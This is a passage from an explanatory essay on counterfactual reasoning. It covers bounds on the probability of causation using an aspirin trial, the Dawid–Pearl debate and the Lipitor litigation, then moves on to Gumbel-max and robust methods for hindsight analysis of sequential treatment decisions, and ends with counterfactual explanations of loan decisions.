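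If the analyst knows that someone recovered but not whether she took aspirin, Dawid and colleagues multiply the probability of causation by the probability that she took it. In the trial, 71% of the people who recovered had taken aspirin, so the probability that aspirin cured a recovered person picked at random is between 43% and 71%.

### Three models of the same trial

Each value of x from 0.18 to 0.30 corresponds to a different account of what aspirin does. The table shows three of them.

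| Model | Recover either way | Recover only with aspirin | Recover only without it | Recover neither way | Probability that aspirin cured Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin never prevents a recovery | 12% | 18% | 0% | 70% | 60% |
| The two outcomes are independent | 3.6% | 26.4% | 8.4% | 61.6% | 88% |
| Nobody recovers both with and without it | 0% | 30% | 12% | 58% | 100% |

In all three models, 30% of people recover if they take aspirin and 12% recover if they don't. The models therefore match the trial exactly and lead to the same forecasts and the same decision about whether to take a tablet. They differ only in what they imply the tablet did for somebody who took it and recovered.

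If the two outcomes are independent, Ann's recovery with aspirin is no evidence about what would have happened without it. Her probability of causation is then 88%, the share of untreated people in the trial who stayed ill. Suppose instead, as in the made-up population, that half of the people in the trial had mild headaches and half had severe ones, that severity is the same with and without the tablet, and that the two outcomes are otherwise independent. Two thirds of those who recover with aspirin have mild headaches, so 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 4% = 14.7% of those who recover with aspirin would also have recovered without it. The probability of causation is then about 85%.

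An analyst can write any of these models as a structural causal model whose background factor has four values, one for each kind of person. The three steps of abduction, action and prediction then produce a single number, which Dawid and Musio regard as misleadingly precise. A Bayesian analyst could also get a definite probability of causation by starting with a prior distribution over the shares of the four kinds of people and updating it with the trial's results. But the answer would depend heavily on the prior however much data the analyst collected, because no data show how the two outcomes are related. Dawid and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate the two recovery rates and report a range. Researchers who need a single answer for longer sequences of decisions often choose one model by assumption, such as the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to each option's log-probability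 and picks the option with the largest sum.

### Assuming that the drug harms no one

An analyst can also get a single number for Ann by assuming monotonicity, which means that anyone who would recover without aspirin would also recover with it. The share who recover only without aspirin, x − 0.18, is then zero, so x is 0.18 and the probability of causation is exactly 60%. Epidemiologists often calculate the same figure by dividing the effect of a treatment by the recovery rate among the treated, here 18/30. As Pearl pointed out in his comment on Dawid's 2000 paper, they don't always state the conditions this requires.

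Monotonicity is a strong assumption, even though it sounds reasonable for aspirin and a headache. The eye treatment violates it by causing blindness in 1% of patients, despite having a very large average benefit because it prevents blindness in the other 99%. A trial alone can refute monotonicity only if the treated group does worse overall.

Pearl noted that researchers can sometimes refute monotonicity, the assumption that aspirin never prevents a recovery, by comparing a trial with ordinary records. If the assumption holds, people who choose for themselves whether to take aspirin must recover at least as often as they would if nobody took it, and no more often than if everybody did. Their recovery rate must therefore lie between 12% and 30%. In the made-up population it is 20.2%, which is within that range. But the same figures are compatible with a drug that prevents recovery in 12% of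 people, so passing this test is only weak support for monotonicity.

### Learning more about Ann or about aspirin

Knowing how severe Ann's headache was raises the lower bound without any assumption about harm. If it was severe, the recovery rates are 20% with aspirin and 4% without it, so the risk ratio is 5 and the probability that aspirin cured her is at least 80%. If it was mild, the rates are 40% and 20%, and the lower bound is 50%.

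If we know that people in the trial differed in severity but not which kind of headache Ann had, the lower bound stays at 60%, because aspirin raises the recovery rate for both kinds. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which a treatment helps one kind of patient and appears to hurt the other. Half of the patients have a certain trait, and 60% of them recover with treatment, compared with 12% without treatment. Among the other half, the rates are 12% and 24%. Across all patients the rates are 36% and 18%, which gives a lower bound of 50%. Using the separate rates raises the bound to 67% for a treated patient who recovered, even if we don't know whether that patient has the trait, because five out of six such patients have it and the bound for patients with the trait is 80%.

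Information about how the drug works can lower the upper bound. Dawid and colleagues consider a treatment that acts entirely through one intermediate step, called a mediator. To illustrate their numbers, suppose aspirin relieves headaches only by reducing some substance in the blood. The substance falls below a critical level in 25% of people who take aspirin and 2.5% of people who don't. Of those below the level, 90% recover, compared with 10% of everyone else. These figures reproduce the trial's recovery rates of 30% with aspirin and 12% without it.

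Aspirin can cure only people whom it moves from one side of the critical level to the other. It moves at most 25 people in 100 below the level, and at most 90% of them recover as a result, or 22.5 people. It might also keep up to 2.5 people above the level who would otherwise have fallen below it, and at most 10% of them, or 0.25 people, could recover because of that. So aspirin caused at most 22.75 of the 30 recoveries, or 76%. The range for Ann narrows from 60–100% to 60–76%, although nobody measured the substance in her blood. The calculation assumes that nothing else affects both the level of the substance and recovery. If aspirin also worked by some other route, the mediator could still help narrow the range, but less reliably. The lower bound stays at 60% in both cases.

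### Adding ordinary records to the trial

So far, we have assumed that the analyst learns nothing new from Ann's decision to take a tablet. An onlooker who doesn't know how bad her headache is can't assume this, because people with severe headaches are more likely to take aspirin. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed that the onlooker can still find bounds by combining data from a trial with records of people who decide for themselves in the way Ann did.

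An onlooker can apply the method to the made-up population without knowing about severity. In the records, half of the people take aspirin, and 18.4% of the others recover. The trial shows that 12% of everybody would recover if nobody took it. Since 12% is the average of 18.4% and 5.6%, only 5.6% of the takers would have recovered without aspirin. The records also show that 22% of the takers recovered with it. Their risk ratio is therefore 22/5.6, or about 3.9, and the probability that aspirin cured a taker who recovered is at least about 75%.

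Combining a trial with other data can even settle the question. The aspirin trial by itself leaves a range of 60% to 100%. Dawid and colleagues pair it with records in which people who took no aspirin and recovered make up 12% of the whole population. The trial implies that only 12% would have recovered if nobody had taken aspirin, and the people who took none account for that entire 12%. So none of the takers would have recovered without aspirin, which means it cured every taker who recovered.

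Records without a trial can be badly misleading, however. In an example from Musio and Dawid, half of a population has an unrecorded characteristic. Among people who have it, 20% are exposed to a product, and exposure reduces the frequency of an outcome from 80% to 20%. In the other half, 80% are exposed, and exposure increases the frequency from 20% to 80%. In the records, 68% of exposed people and 68% of unexposed people have the outcome. An analyst who assumed no confounding would put the probability of causation between 0 and 47%. With data on the characteristic, he would find that the probability is at least 71%. With a trial and the records but no data on the characteristic, Tian and Pearl's method gives a correct but less informative lower bound of 53%.

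### Can anyone test a counterfactual about one person?

Dawid argued in 2000 that nobody can observe a counterfactual quantity or check the assumptions analysts make about it, even though the analysts' conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He proposed that models should lead to the same inferences if no observation could tell them apart, a principle he called Jeffreys's law. The three models of the aspirin trial violate this principle, because they match on everything the trial can measure but put Ann's probability at 60%, 88% and 100%.

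Pearl replied that the objection is either empty or self-contradictory. If a conclusion about Ann has no practical consequences, its dependence on a doubtful assumption does no harm. If it has consequences, we can test the assumption by seeing how decisions based on the conclusion turn out. He compared counterfactuals to Ohm's law, which fixes the ratio of voltage to current in a resistor. An engineer who measures the voltage at 2 amps can work out what it would have been at 3 amps, then turn up the current and check.

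Pearl read Ann's question in the same way, as shorthand for a prediction about how likely aspirin is to help her next time, given that it worked this time. Researchers could find this out by following people through many headaches and comparing those who had a good experience with aspirin to everyone else.

That experiment could distinguish the three models if each person's pair of potential outcomes stayed the same from one headache to the next. Researchers would take people who recovered with aspirin and leave their next headache untreated. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, 40% of them would recover. If the two outcomes are independent, 12% would, and if nobody recovers both with and without aspirin, none would. But Dawid and Musio consider it unreasonable in most contexts to assume that the pair stays the same. If each headache brought an entirely new pair, 12% would recover untreated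 under all three models, so the experiment could not distinguish them. Ohm's law is easier to test because the resistor does not change between measurements.

Pearl noted that his experiment assumes people's characteristics stay the same, and said this can be tested in principle. But Ann's question is also about the circumstances of one particular headache, which may not recur.

Pearl's argument from consequences also fits some decisions better than others. If a doctor relies on a counterfactual to choose future treatments, we can see how the patients do. A court order for a drug company to pay damages also has large consequences, but normally nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the drug caused the patient's illness.

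Pearl's wider complaint was that Dawid wanted to ban any theory with untestable terms, when it is enough for the questions to be testable. He pointed out that Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky better than the Greeks, but the Greeks' wild speculation about its mechanisms led Eratosthenes to measure the Earth. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals in a theory, but it doesn't supply the missing number for Ann, and Pearl did not claim that it did. He wrote that identifying the answer to her question requires monotonicity as well as a randomised treatment.

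Both sides therefore agree on the mathematics of the bounds and that the trial alone does not answer the question. They disagree about how far to trust an assumption that would narrow the range to a single answer. Pearl expects a scientist to defend such assumptions with what she knows about the mechanism. Dawid and Musio reply that such knowledge can make the answer less arbitrary but generally cannot remove the arbitrariness, part of which comes from the choice of imagined world.

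The exchange has continued for more than twenty years. *On the Causes of Effects* (Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg, 2015) used Pearl's notation to show where its approach to attribution differed from his. *Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022) compared Pearl's framework with Dawid's theory of decisions and found them compatible in many respects. Dawid replied that Pearl had misunderstood the theory because he was attached to causal diagrams that leave out a component Dawid adds. By 2023 the argument had moved to the treatment of individual patients, where Dawid and Senn called the approach of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided".

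### Lipitor and the "but for" test

A court that hears an attribution question has to reach a verdict, even if the evidence supports only a range. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action, the same counterfactual that defines the probability of causation. In 2014, a court in South Carolina began to hear the claims of more than three thousand women who said that Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. Dawid and Musio explain that the women had to prove both general causation, meaning that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and specific causation, meaning that it caused diabetes in the woman who was suing.

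On general causation, the judge allowed the women's expert to testify only about the 80-milligram dose. He had found no statistically significant association between diabetes and the 10-milligram dose, and had inferred his conclusions about 20 and 40 milligrams from the results for 10 and 80.

Specific causation came up in the case of Juanita Hempstead, one of several test cases. Her medical expert concluded that Lipitor had contributed substantially to her diabetes. Hempstead had other risk factors, including her age, weight and family history, and some of them raised the risk much more than Lipitor did. The expert answered that studies that adjusted for age and weight still found a higher risk with Lipitor. The judge excluded the expert's testimony, partly because she had not explained why the other factors alone were not responsible, and an appeals court agreed.

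This requirement amounts to asking for evidence about R₀, whether Hempstead would have developed diabetes without the drug. The expert's studies compared groups. If they were right, the risk ratio was above 1, but that alone shows only that the probability of causation was above zero. None of the other women produced adequate evidence of specific causation either, and the judge ruled for Pfizer, which makes Lipitor, in all of the cases. He based the ruling on how the experts had reasoned and what evidence remained without them, and he did not have to estimate a probability of causation. The ruling doesn't show that Lipitor had no part in Hempstead's diabetes.

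Even an expert with perfect data has to decide what "but for" refers to. Dawid and Musio's version of Juanita takes 80 milligrams a day for three years. The lawyers could ask whether she would have developed diabetes on 40 milligrams, or after two years, or with no Lipitor at all. They could also ask whether she would ever have developed it, or whether she would have developed it within a year of stopping the drug. Each question has its own probability of causation. If the harm is death, the question needs a time limit, because everyone eventually dies with or without the drug.

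Showing that something else caused the illness doesn't clear the drug, either. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, who smoked for 20 years beside a busy, polluted road and developed lung cancer. It may be true that removing either one alone, the smoking or the pollution, would have prevented his cancer. The two probabilities of causation can therefore add up to more than 100%, so Dawid and colleagues prefer to call smoking "a cause" of Ted's cancer rather than "the cause".

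Using the bounds in court also requires an argument that the study applies to the claimant. Dawid and colleagues set three conditions: the study's treated and untreated groups must be comparable, the claimant must respond as people in the study do, and her decision to take the drug must not be further evidence about her health. They discuss benfluorex, a French diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. The French authorities withdrew it after studies linked it to heart valve disease. One study of more than a million diabetic patients found a risk ratio of 3.1 (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 4.0). If all three conditions held, the lower bound on the probability of causation would be about 68%, with a confidence interval from 58% to 75%. But the researchers adjusted only crudely for differences between the groups, so the first condition is doubtful.

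Dawid and colleagues end their 2017 paper by sympathizing with a judge who learns that the probability of causation is between 40% and 80%. A claimant normally has to show a probability above 50% that the drug harmed her. With no other evidence, she may lose because the lower bound is 40%, even though the probability could be as high as 80%.

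## Finding the past actions that would have led to a better outcome

People who make many decisions in a row, such as a doctor who adjusts a treatment every day, often want to know which of those decisions to reconsider. In their tutorial *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) imagine a doctor, Alice, who wonders whether a different series of treatments would have improved her patient John's condition. One answer in the tutorial is to replace early vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) with fluids and give higher doses of vasopressors later. According to the model, the patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, would then have been lower overall.

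A counterfactual explanation states a small change to past actions that would have led to a different result. To produce one, a program has to estimate what would have happened under alternative actions and search a very large number of alternatives for a good one. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) started work on methods that do this for a series of decisions.

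### One patient and two therapies

Suppose therapy A helps 30% of patients like John and therapy B helps 60%. Alice gave him A, and he did not improve. Before she chose, his chance of improving with B was 60%. Now she knows that he is one of the 70 in 100 such patients whom A does not help, and she wants to know how many of those 70 would have improved with B.

If B helps everyone whom A helps, then 30 of the 60 patients it helps would also have improved with A, and the other 30 are among the 70 whom A does not help. John's chance with B would have been 30/70, or 43%. If B helps nobody whom A helps, all 60 are among those 70, and his chance would have been 60/70, or 86%. Trials of the two therapies would show success rates of 30% and 60% in both cases, so they can only place John's chance between 43% and 86%, just as the aspirin trial gave only a range for Ann.

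Ranges are awkward for a long series of decisions because uncertainty builds up with each step. Tsirtsis and his co-authors instead chose a single causal model, the Gumbel-max model, which gives 43%.

### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced this model for decisions whose results fall into separate categories. It gives each possible result a score, which is the logarithm of the result's probability under the chosen action plus a random number, and the result with the highest score happens:

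result = the s with the largest value of log P(s | state, action) + U_s.

The random numbers U_s, one for each possible result, come from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. With this distribution, each result occurs with exactly its assigned probability, so the model can reproduce any set of forecasts. The random numbers are the background factors, so they stay the same when the action changes.

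Here is one possible draw for a patient like John.

| | Improves | Does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Score with therapy A | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 |
| Score with therapy B | −0.51 + 0.50 = −0.01 | −0.92 + 0.20 = −0.72 |

This patient does not improve with A but would have improved with B. Alice can't see John's random numbers, but she knows that he didn't improve with A, which rules out every draw in which he would have. In 43% of the remaining draws, he would have improved with B.

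With two possible results, only the difference between the two random numbers matters. A patient improves with A if U for "improves" exceeds the other U by more than 0.85, and with B if it is no more than 0.41 below the other U. Anyone who would improve with A would also improve with B. For John, then, the Gumbel-max model amounts to the monotonicity assumption from the aspirin trial, that the therapy with the better average result helps every patient whom the other would have helped.

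### Counterfactual stability

With more than two results, the model has a weaker property that Oberst and Sontag called counterfactual stability. Suppose action a led to result y. Under another action b, a different result z could have happened only if the change of action favours z over y. Formally, z has a counterfactual probability of zero whenever

P(y | b) / P(y | a) ≥ P(z | b) / P(z | a).

This is because result y had the highest score under a, and switching to b adds the logarithm of the left-hand ratio to the score of y and the logarithm of the right-hand ratio to the score of z. If y's score gains at least as much as z's, z's score cannot exceed y's.

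Suppose therapy A leaves 20% of patients worse, 40% unchanged and 40% better, while therapy C leaves 25% worse, 55% unchanged and 20% better. A patient received therapy A and her condition did not change. Being unchanged is 1.375 times as likely with C as with A, while getting worse is only 1.25 times as likely, so the Gumbel-max model implies that she would certainly have been unchanged with C too.

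Another model with the same percentages gives a different answer. It draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each patient, with the lowest numbers for patients who get worse and the highest for those who get better. Patients with numbers from 0.20 to 0.60 are unchanged under A, and those from 0.25 to 0.80 are unchanged under C. An eighth of the patients who were unchanged under A have numbers between 0.20 and 0.25, and would have got worse under C. This model violates stability, but no trial of the two therapies could distinguish it from the Gumbel-max model.

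Stability can be badly wrong, although it sounds like common sense. In the eye hospital, 1% of patients go blind with the treatment and 99% without it. Because blindness is 99 times as likely without treatment, stability implies that a patient who went blind after treatment would certainly have gone blind without it. In the hospital's equations, however, the treatment blinds exactly those patients who would have kept their sight if left untreated. An analyst who knew only the two rates and used the Gumbel-max model would therefore reach the opposite of the right answer about her. Without any assumption about the mechanism, the analyst could only say that her chance of going blind untreated was between 0 and 100%.

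### From one decision to a whole record

Tsirtsis and his co-authors model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the patient is in one of a fixed number of states, the doctor chooses an action, and the patient moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Each step also has a numerical reward, which might be higher for milder symptoms, and the outcome of the series is the sum of the rewards.

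These probabilities are enough to plan treatment for the next patient. To look back on this one, the program replaces them with new ones for each step of her record. It draws many sets of random numbers and discards the sets that would have produced a different result from the one in the record. For any state s and action a, the new probability of moving to s′ is the share of the remaining sets that lead there:

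P_t(s′ | s, a) ≈ (number of remaining sets in which s and a lead to s′) / (number of remaining sets).

The subscript t shows that each step has its own probabilities, because something different happened at each step. If the program keeps the recorded state and action, the recorded result has probability 1. The program also needs probabilities for states the patient was never in at that step, because a different action in the first week may put her in a different state by the fifth.

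### The best sequence with at most k changes

A list of twenty different actions would not help Alice much, so the method looks for the best outcome she could have achieved by changing at most k of her actions. Even the new probabilities leave some doubt about where a changed action would have led, so the method produces a policy, which gives an action for each state the patient might have reached. Each imagined course of treatment that follows the policy yields its own list of at most k changes.

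The program works backwards from the end of the record. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward that the decision-maker could have collected over the last r steps, starting from state s, with at most c changes left to make. At each step there are two options. She can repeat the recorded action a_t and keep all c changes, or she can take a different action and have c − 1 left:

h(s, r, c) = max { R(s, a_t) + Σ P_t(s′ | s, a_t) h(s′, r − 1, c), max over a ≠ a_t of [ R(s, a) + Σ P_t(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) ] }.

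R is the reward for the step, and the sums run over all possible next states s′. With no changes left, only the first option is available. No reward remains after the last step, so h(s, 0, c) is zero.

Suppose John came to three weekly appointments and was unwell at all of them. Alice gave him therapy A at the first two, and she wants him to be well at as many appointments as possible. Under either therapy, a patient who is well has an 80% chance of staying well until the next appointment. The program starts with the second appointment. If John had still been unwell then, A would have left him unwell, as it did, and B would have had a 43% chance of making him well by the third appointment. If he had been well, his chance of staying well would have been (0.8 − 0.3)/0.7, or 71%. This is less than 80% because we know from the record that his luck was poor that week.

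If Alice could have changed only one action, she would have done best to give B at the first appointment. John would then have been well at 0.43 × 1.71 ≈ 0.73 appointments on average, compared with 0.43 if she had made the change at the second. With two changes, the best policy would have been to give B first and repeat it only if John was still unwell, for an average of 0.98. A doctor who planned this policy before treating John would have expected an average of 1.32.

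Tsirtsis and his co-authors proved that this recursion always finds the best policy. Its running time grows in proportion to n²mTk, where n is the number of states, m the number of actions, T the number of steps and k the maximum number of actions that may be changed. With 10 actions and 20 steps, up to three actions can be changed in about 850,000 ways, but the program doesn't have to list them.

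### Tests on simulated decisions and on therapy records

The authors first tested the method on simulated decision processes with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. Higher-numbered states earned higher rewards. Each action in each state had one most likely result, and a parameter α controlled how often something else happened. The decision-maker took the best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The authors created 10 such processes and recorded 50 series of decisions from each.

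For each of these 500 series, the policy improved on the recorded outcome on average, and the improvement grew as the program was allowed to change more actions. The paper notes that this is unsurprising, because a program that found nothing better could always repeat the recorded actions. The results for uncertainty are more informative. When α was higher, the average outcome was lower but the relative improvement from hindsight was larger. The number of different explanations grew rapidly with k, so the paper suggests that a small k may be better if a person is to read them.

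The authors note that even the best possible policy can produce a series of actions that turns out to be suboptimal in retrospect. The large improvements under uncertainty therefore do not mean that the decision-maker chose badly. If Alice had followed the best policy, she would have been unlucky, and she could see in hindsight where.

They then used records from a clinical trial in which patients with mild to moderate depression received cognitive behavioural therapy. The authors dropped the four of the 77 patients who had attended fewer than 10 sessions. The other 73 each had up to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity from a standard questionnaire patients filled in at each session. The action was the theme the therapist chose, which the authors grouped into 11 types. A session earned 5 points at the lowest severity and 1 at the highest.

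With up to three changes to their therapists' choices, most patients would have done only slightly better. The average outcome would have improved by more than 3% for 20% of patients. For a patient who averaged 3 points over 20 sessions, a 3% improvement is about 1.8 points in total, or one severity level lower in about two sessions. The researchers concluded that most therapists' choices had been close to optimal in retrospect. Allowing more than three changes made little difference, and with up to four, each patient had fewer than 10 different explanations on average.

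Three changes to one patient's therapy would have improved her average outcome by 9.5%. Across 1,000 imagined courses of her therapy, the changes fell mostly on three sessions, the earliest when her depression had started to worsen after a period of recovery. The policy often replaced cognitive restructuring, in which patients examine their own patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which focuses on pleasant activities and daily routine. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial told the authors that this made sense because restructuring is very hard to apply when symptoms are severe.

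These improvements are the model's own estimates. The psychologist's comment supports the rule of preferring behavioural activation when symptoms are severe, which therapists could apply in advance, but it isn't evidence about what would have happened to this patient. The probabilities came from at most 1,460 sessions spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme, an average of fewer than 27 per combination. Therapists may also choose themes for reasons that the severity score leaves out, which would confound the probabilities in the same way as the aspirin records.

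The authors acknowledged that the value of the explanations depends heavily on the Gumbel-max model and that they had tested the method on only one real dataset. They proposed trying other causal models and showing the explanations to the therapists who made the decisions.

### Choosing which cases an expert should review

Oberst and Sontag had built the Gumbel-max model for a different purpose: to check treatment policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. Researchers can't simply try such a policy on patients, and estimates from past records can fail. Oberst and Sontag's conference slides list confounding, small samples and badly specified rewards as reasons. Their procedure estimates how each recorded patient's outcome would have differed under the new policy, so that doctors can read the records with the largest differences.

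Suppose 100 patients had therapy A, 30 of them improved, and a program recommends therapy B for all 100. The forecast is that 60 would have improved with B. Under the Gumbel-max model, the 30 who improved with A would also have improved with B, as would 30 (43%) of the other 70. The forecast gain therefore comes entirely from those 70, so an expert who doubts it should read their records.

Oberst and Sontag demonstrated the procedure on simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and each of three treatments is on or off at every step. Oberst's (2019) master's thesis, *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models*, describes the imagined trajectories as showing a model's "implicit belief" about what would have happened. This use of the method is modest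 and defensible, because a doctor who finds a particular claim absurd learns something about the model or the policy without having to accept the counterfactual as true.

However, the total can't show whether the counterfactuals are correct. If B helped none of the 30 patients who improved with A, it would have to help 60 of the other 70, and the total would still be 60. Every causal model that fits the two rates gives the right total, but these models differ in which patients B would help.

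### When the imagined patient no longer resembles the real one

Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, found a problem that grows with the length of the record. An early change can lead the imagined patient into states far from the real patient's, and what happened to the real patient may then have no influence on the rest of the imagined patient's path.

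Suppose that in the fifth week the real patient was severely ill and could only stay severely ill or become moderately ill. In the imagined course she is only mildly ill that week and can stay that way or recover. The Gumbel-max model has a separate random number for each possible result. From the record we can infer something about the numbers for "severe" and "moderate" but nothing about those for "mild" and "recovered", so the new probabilities for that week are the same as the original ones. Kazemi and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the real and imagined patients have no possible next state in common. From that point on, the program is making an ordinary prediction, although it presents the result as what would have happened to this patient.

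One method keeps the imagined course of events close to the record. The user sets the number of steps within which the imagined course must be able to reach a point where the record still matters. The program deletes every state that fails this test and every action that might lead to a deleted state. It then searches the remaining states and actions for the best policy that makes only a limited number of changes to the recorded actions.

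The remedy works well when the recorded decisions were mediocre and less well when they ended in disaster. In simulated sepsis cases where the patient had neither died nor left hospital by the end, a window of three steps was enough to find the best policy. When the record ended in disaster, the program needed a much longer window to find anything better, because a good outcome depended on different treatments at the very start, which led far from the record. In a simulated epidemic with one infected person, nine susceptible people and a policy of doing nothing, the best unrestricted policy was to vaccinate the infected person at once, which can be worked out without knowing how the epidemic went. Knowing the details of a particular case therefore helps least after the worst outcomes, when people are most likely to want that kind of hindsight.

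The test for influence also checks only whether the records have any influence, not how much. The therapy study uses probabilities that allow every severity level to follow every other, so the records never lose all influence by this definition, although they may have very little.

Part of the problem comes from the Gumbel-max model rather than the patient's situation. Suppose the patient had a 70% chance of staying severely ill, and did, but would have had a 60% chance of recovering if her illness had been mild. The Gumbel-max model puts her counterfactual chance of recovery at 60%, the same as the prediction. The percentages alone are consistent with anything from 43% to 86%, as they were for John. If the week went badly because she had slept poorly, for example, that could well have affected her in the milder state too.

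The framework also draws new random numbers at every step, independently of the earlier ones. In the blood-pressure example, this treats all the chance variation in a patient's response as specific to the occasion, and none of it as a lasting sensitivity. If John responds unusually badly to A, the first few weeks of his record should change what we infer about the later ones, but in this framework they do so only through his current state.

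Kazemi and colleagues add a practical objection to limiting the number of changes. If an early change would have cured John by the third week, a program with no changes left must keep giving him the treatments Alice gave him when, in reality, he was still ill.

### Bounds over every compatible model

Three of the same researchers returned to the problem with a method that avoids choosing one causal model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any model compatible with the decision process would give. If the recorded result had probability p, and another action would have led to some other result with probability q, then with no further assumptions

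max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, q / p).

For John, p is 0.7 and q is 0.6, which gives 43% and 86%.

Earlier methods found such bounds by searching over every possible causal mechanism. A mechanism specifies what each action would lead to in each state. The therapy study has five severity levels and 11 themes, so there are 5⁵⁵ such mechanisms, a number with 39 digits. Lally and colleagues proved that short formulas always give the bounds. In their tests, the formulas were 4 to 251 times faster than the sampling that the Gumbel-max model requires.

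The bounds are often wide, so the authors narrow them by assuming counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from the monotonicity assumed for aspirin. Under counterfactual monotonicity, seeing a result can't make it less likely in the imagined case, and a result that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely.

They introduced the second assumption because the Gumbel-max model can break it. In their example, a process in state 0 could have moved to any of three states, and it moved to state 1. Had it started in state 1, it would have had a 40% chance of going to state 0 and a 60% chance of going to state 2. Given the observed move, the Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 35% and 65%, so state 2 becomes more likely even though the process could have gone there and did not. With no assumptions, each probability could be anything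 from 0 to 100%. With both assumptions, they are exactly 40% and 60%.

For John, the assumptions lower the upper bound from 86% to 60%, because under them his failure to improve with A can't raise his chances with B. In reality it might, for example if some patients respond only to A and others only to B. For the eye patient, the stability assumption again gives a wrong answer, this time a wrong bound. The paper recommends removing the assumptions if an expert thinks they don't hold, and the bounds in its tests were only slightly wider without them. In the sepsis simulator, the average width was 0.138 with both assumptions and 0.140 with neither.

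The program then looks for the policy with the best result in the worst compatible case. In tests on 100 recorded paths in each of five simulated settings, this policy had a higher worst-case average reward than the Gumbel-max policy in every setting. In the sepsis setting, the new policy scored 1,660 and the Gumbel-max policy scored −85. This comparison favours a method designed for the worst case. On average results, the Gumbel-max policy did better on a sepsis record that ended in catastrophe, although neither policy reliably improved on the recorded outcome.

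In uncertain settings, the cautious policy often repeats the recorded actions because no alternative is guaranteed to have been better. When it does, someone like Alice can conclude that no change to her decisions was guaranteed to help, but not that her decisions were the best possible.

### Probabilities from limited data

So far we have assumed that the 30% and 60% are exact. In practice they are estimated from records, and they are uncertain when there are few records. Suppose we know from the data only that A fails 60% to 80% of patients and that B helps 50% to 70%. The range for John then widens from 43–86% to 17–100%.

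Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) account for uncertainty about both the probabilities and the causal model in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They put a confidence interval around each probability, then bound the counterfactual answer over every set of probabilities within the intervals and every causal model that fits those probabilities. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the bounds contain the true answer with at least 90% confidence.

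One test of the method used a small grid world, where a program moves between squares to reach a goal without falling into a fire. The true average reward of a good policy was 333. With exact probabilities, the average bounds on its counterfactual reward were 249 and 387. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 simulated paths, the bounds widened to 183 and 398, and with a million paths they were 241 and 389. The therapy study had far less data, from 73 patients.

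Tsirtsis and his co-authors fixed the number of changes and looked for the best outcome, whereas Lally and colleagues fix an outcome and look for the fewest changes that would have guaranteed it on average, whichever compatible model is true. The same search with the Gumbel-max model often found a smaller number, particularly in the grid world and in a simulated aircraft task. Someone who relied on that number might conclude that one different decision would have been enough, when the evidence supports this only under one model.

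The smallest number of changes needed also depends on what we compare the outcome with. In one recorded path, the program fell into the fire. Moving back towards the start, a change of one action, would have avoided the fire in most cases, but the program would never have reached the goal. With two changes, including the step that led into the fire, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time. The authors relate this to the philosophical idea of an actual cause, a smallest set of actions that would have changed the outcome if the person had done them differently and kept everything else she did the same. Identifying one exactly requires knowing the equations and the background factors of the case, so they ask only that the better outcome hold on average in every model that the data allow.

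## Explaining a model's decision to the person it concerns

Unlike Alice, the person looking back often did not make the decision. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, and she asks why. The program may depend on millions of numbers, so describing how it works would not help her much. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the outputs of such programs understandable, often offer her a counterfactual explanation, which here means a small change to the information about her that would have led to a different result.

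### The smallest change that would have brought a loan

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), developed the idea for programs that sort documents, such as one that labels websites with adult content. Their explanation is a set of words whose removal would have changed the page's label, when removing only some of them would not have. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), extended the definition to other decisions. In their example, a bank flags a card payment as suspicious. If it would not have done so without the information that the payment took place abroad, the location is an explanation. If the payment was also to a casino, and leaving out that fact alone would also have prevented the flag, the casino is another explanation.

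Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations for people affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants. An applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that the bank would have offered him a loan if he had earned £45,000. All his other details stay the same in this comparison, and the change should be as small as possible. If h(x) is the decision for someone with details x, the explanation is

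the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) such that h(x′) ≠ h(x).

The tutorial that introduced Alice and John has a similar applicant, Kate, who earns €50,000 and has €6,000 in savings. Its slides were published by MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems. Suppose the bank approves a loan if income plus twice savings is at least €67,000. Kate's total is €50,000 + 2 × €6,000 = €62,000, so the bank refuses. It would have approved the loan if she had earned €5,000 more.

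It would also have approved if she had saved 2,500 more, which is a smaller change in euros. But 2,500 is 42% of Kate's savings, whereas 5,000 is only 10% of her income, so the nearest change in percentage terms is 5,000 more income. Wachter and colleagues do not think any one measure of distance is right for every case, and they suggest several different explanations will often help a person more than the nearest one alone.

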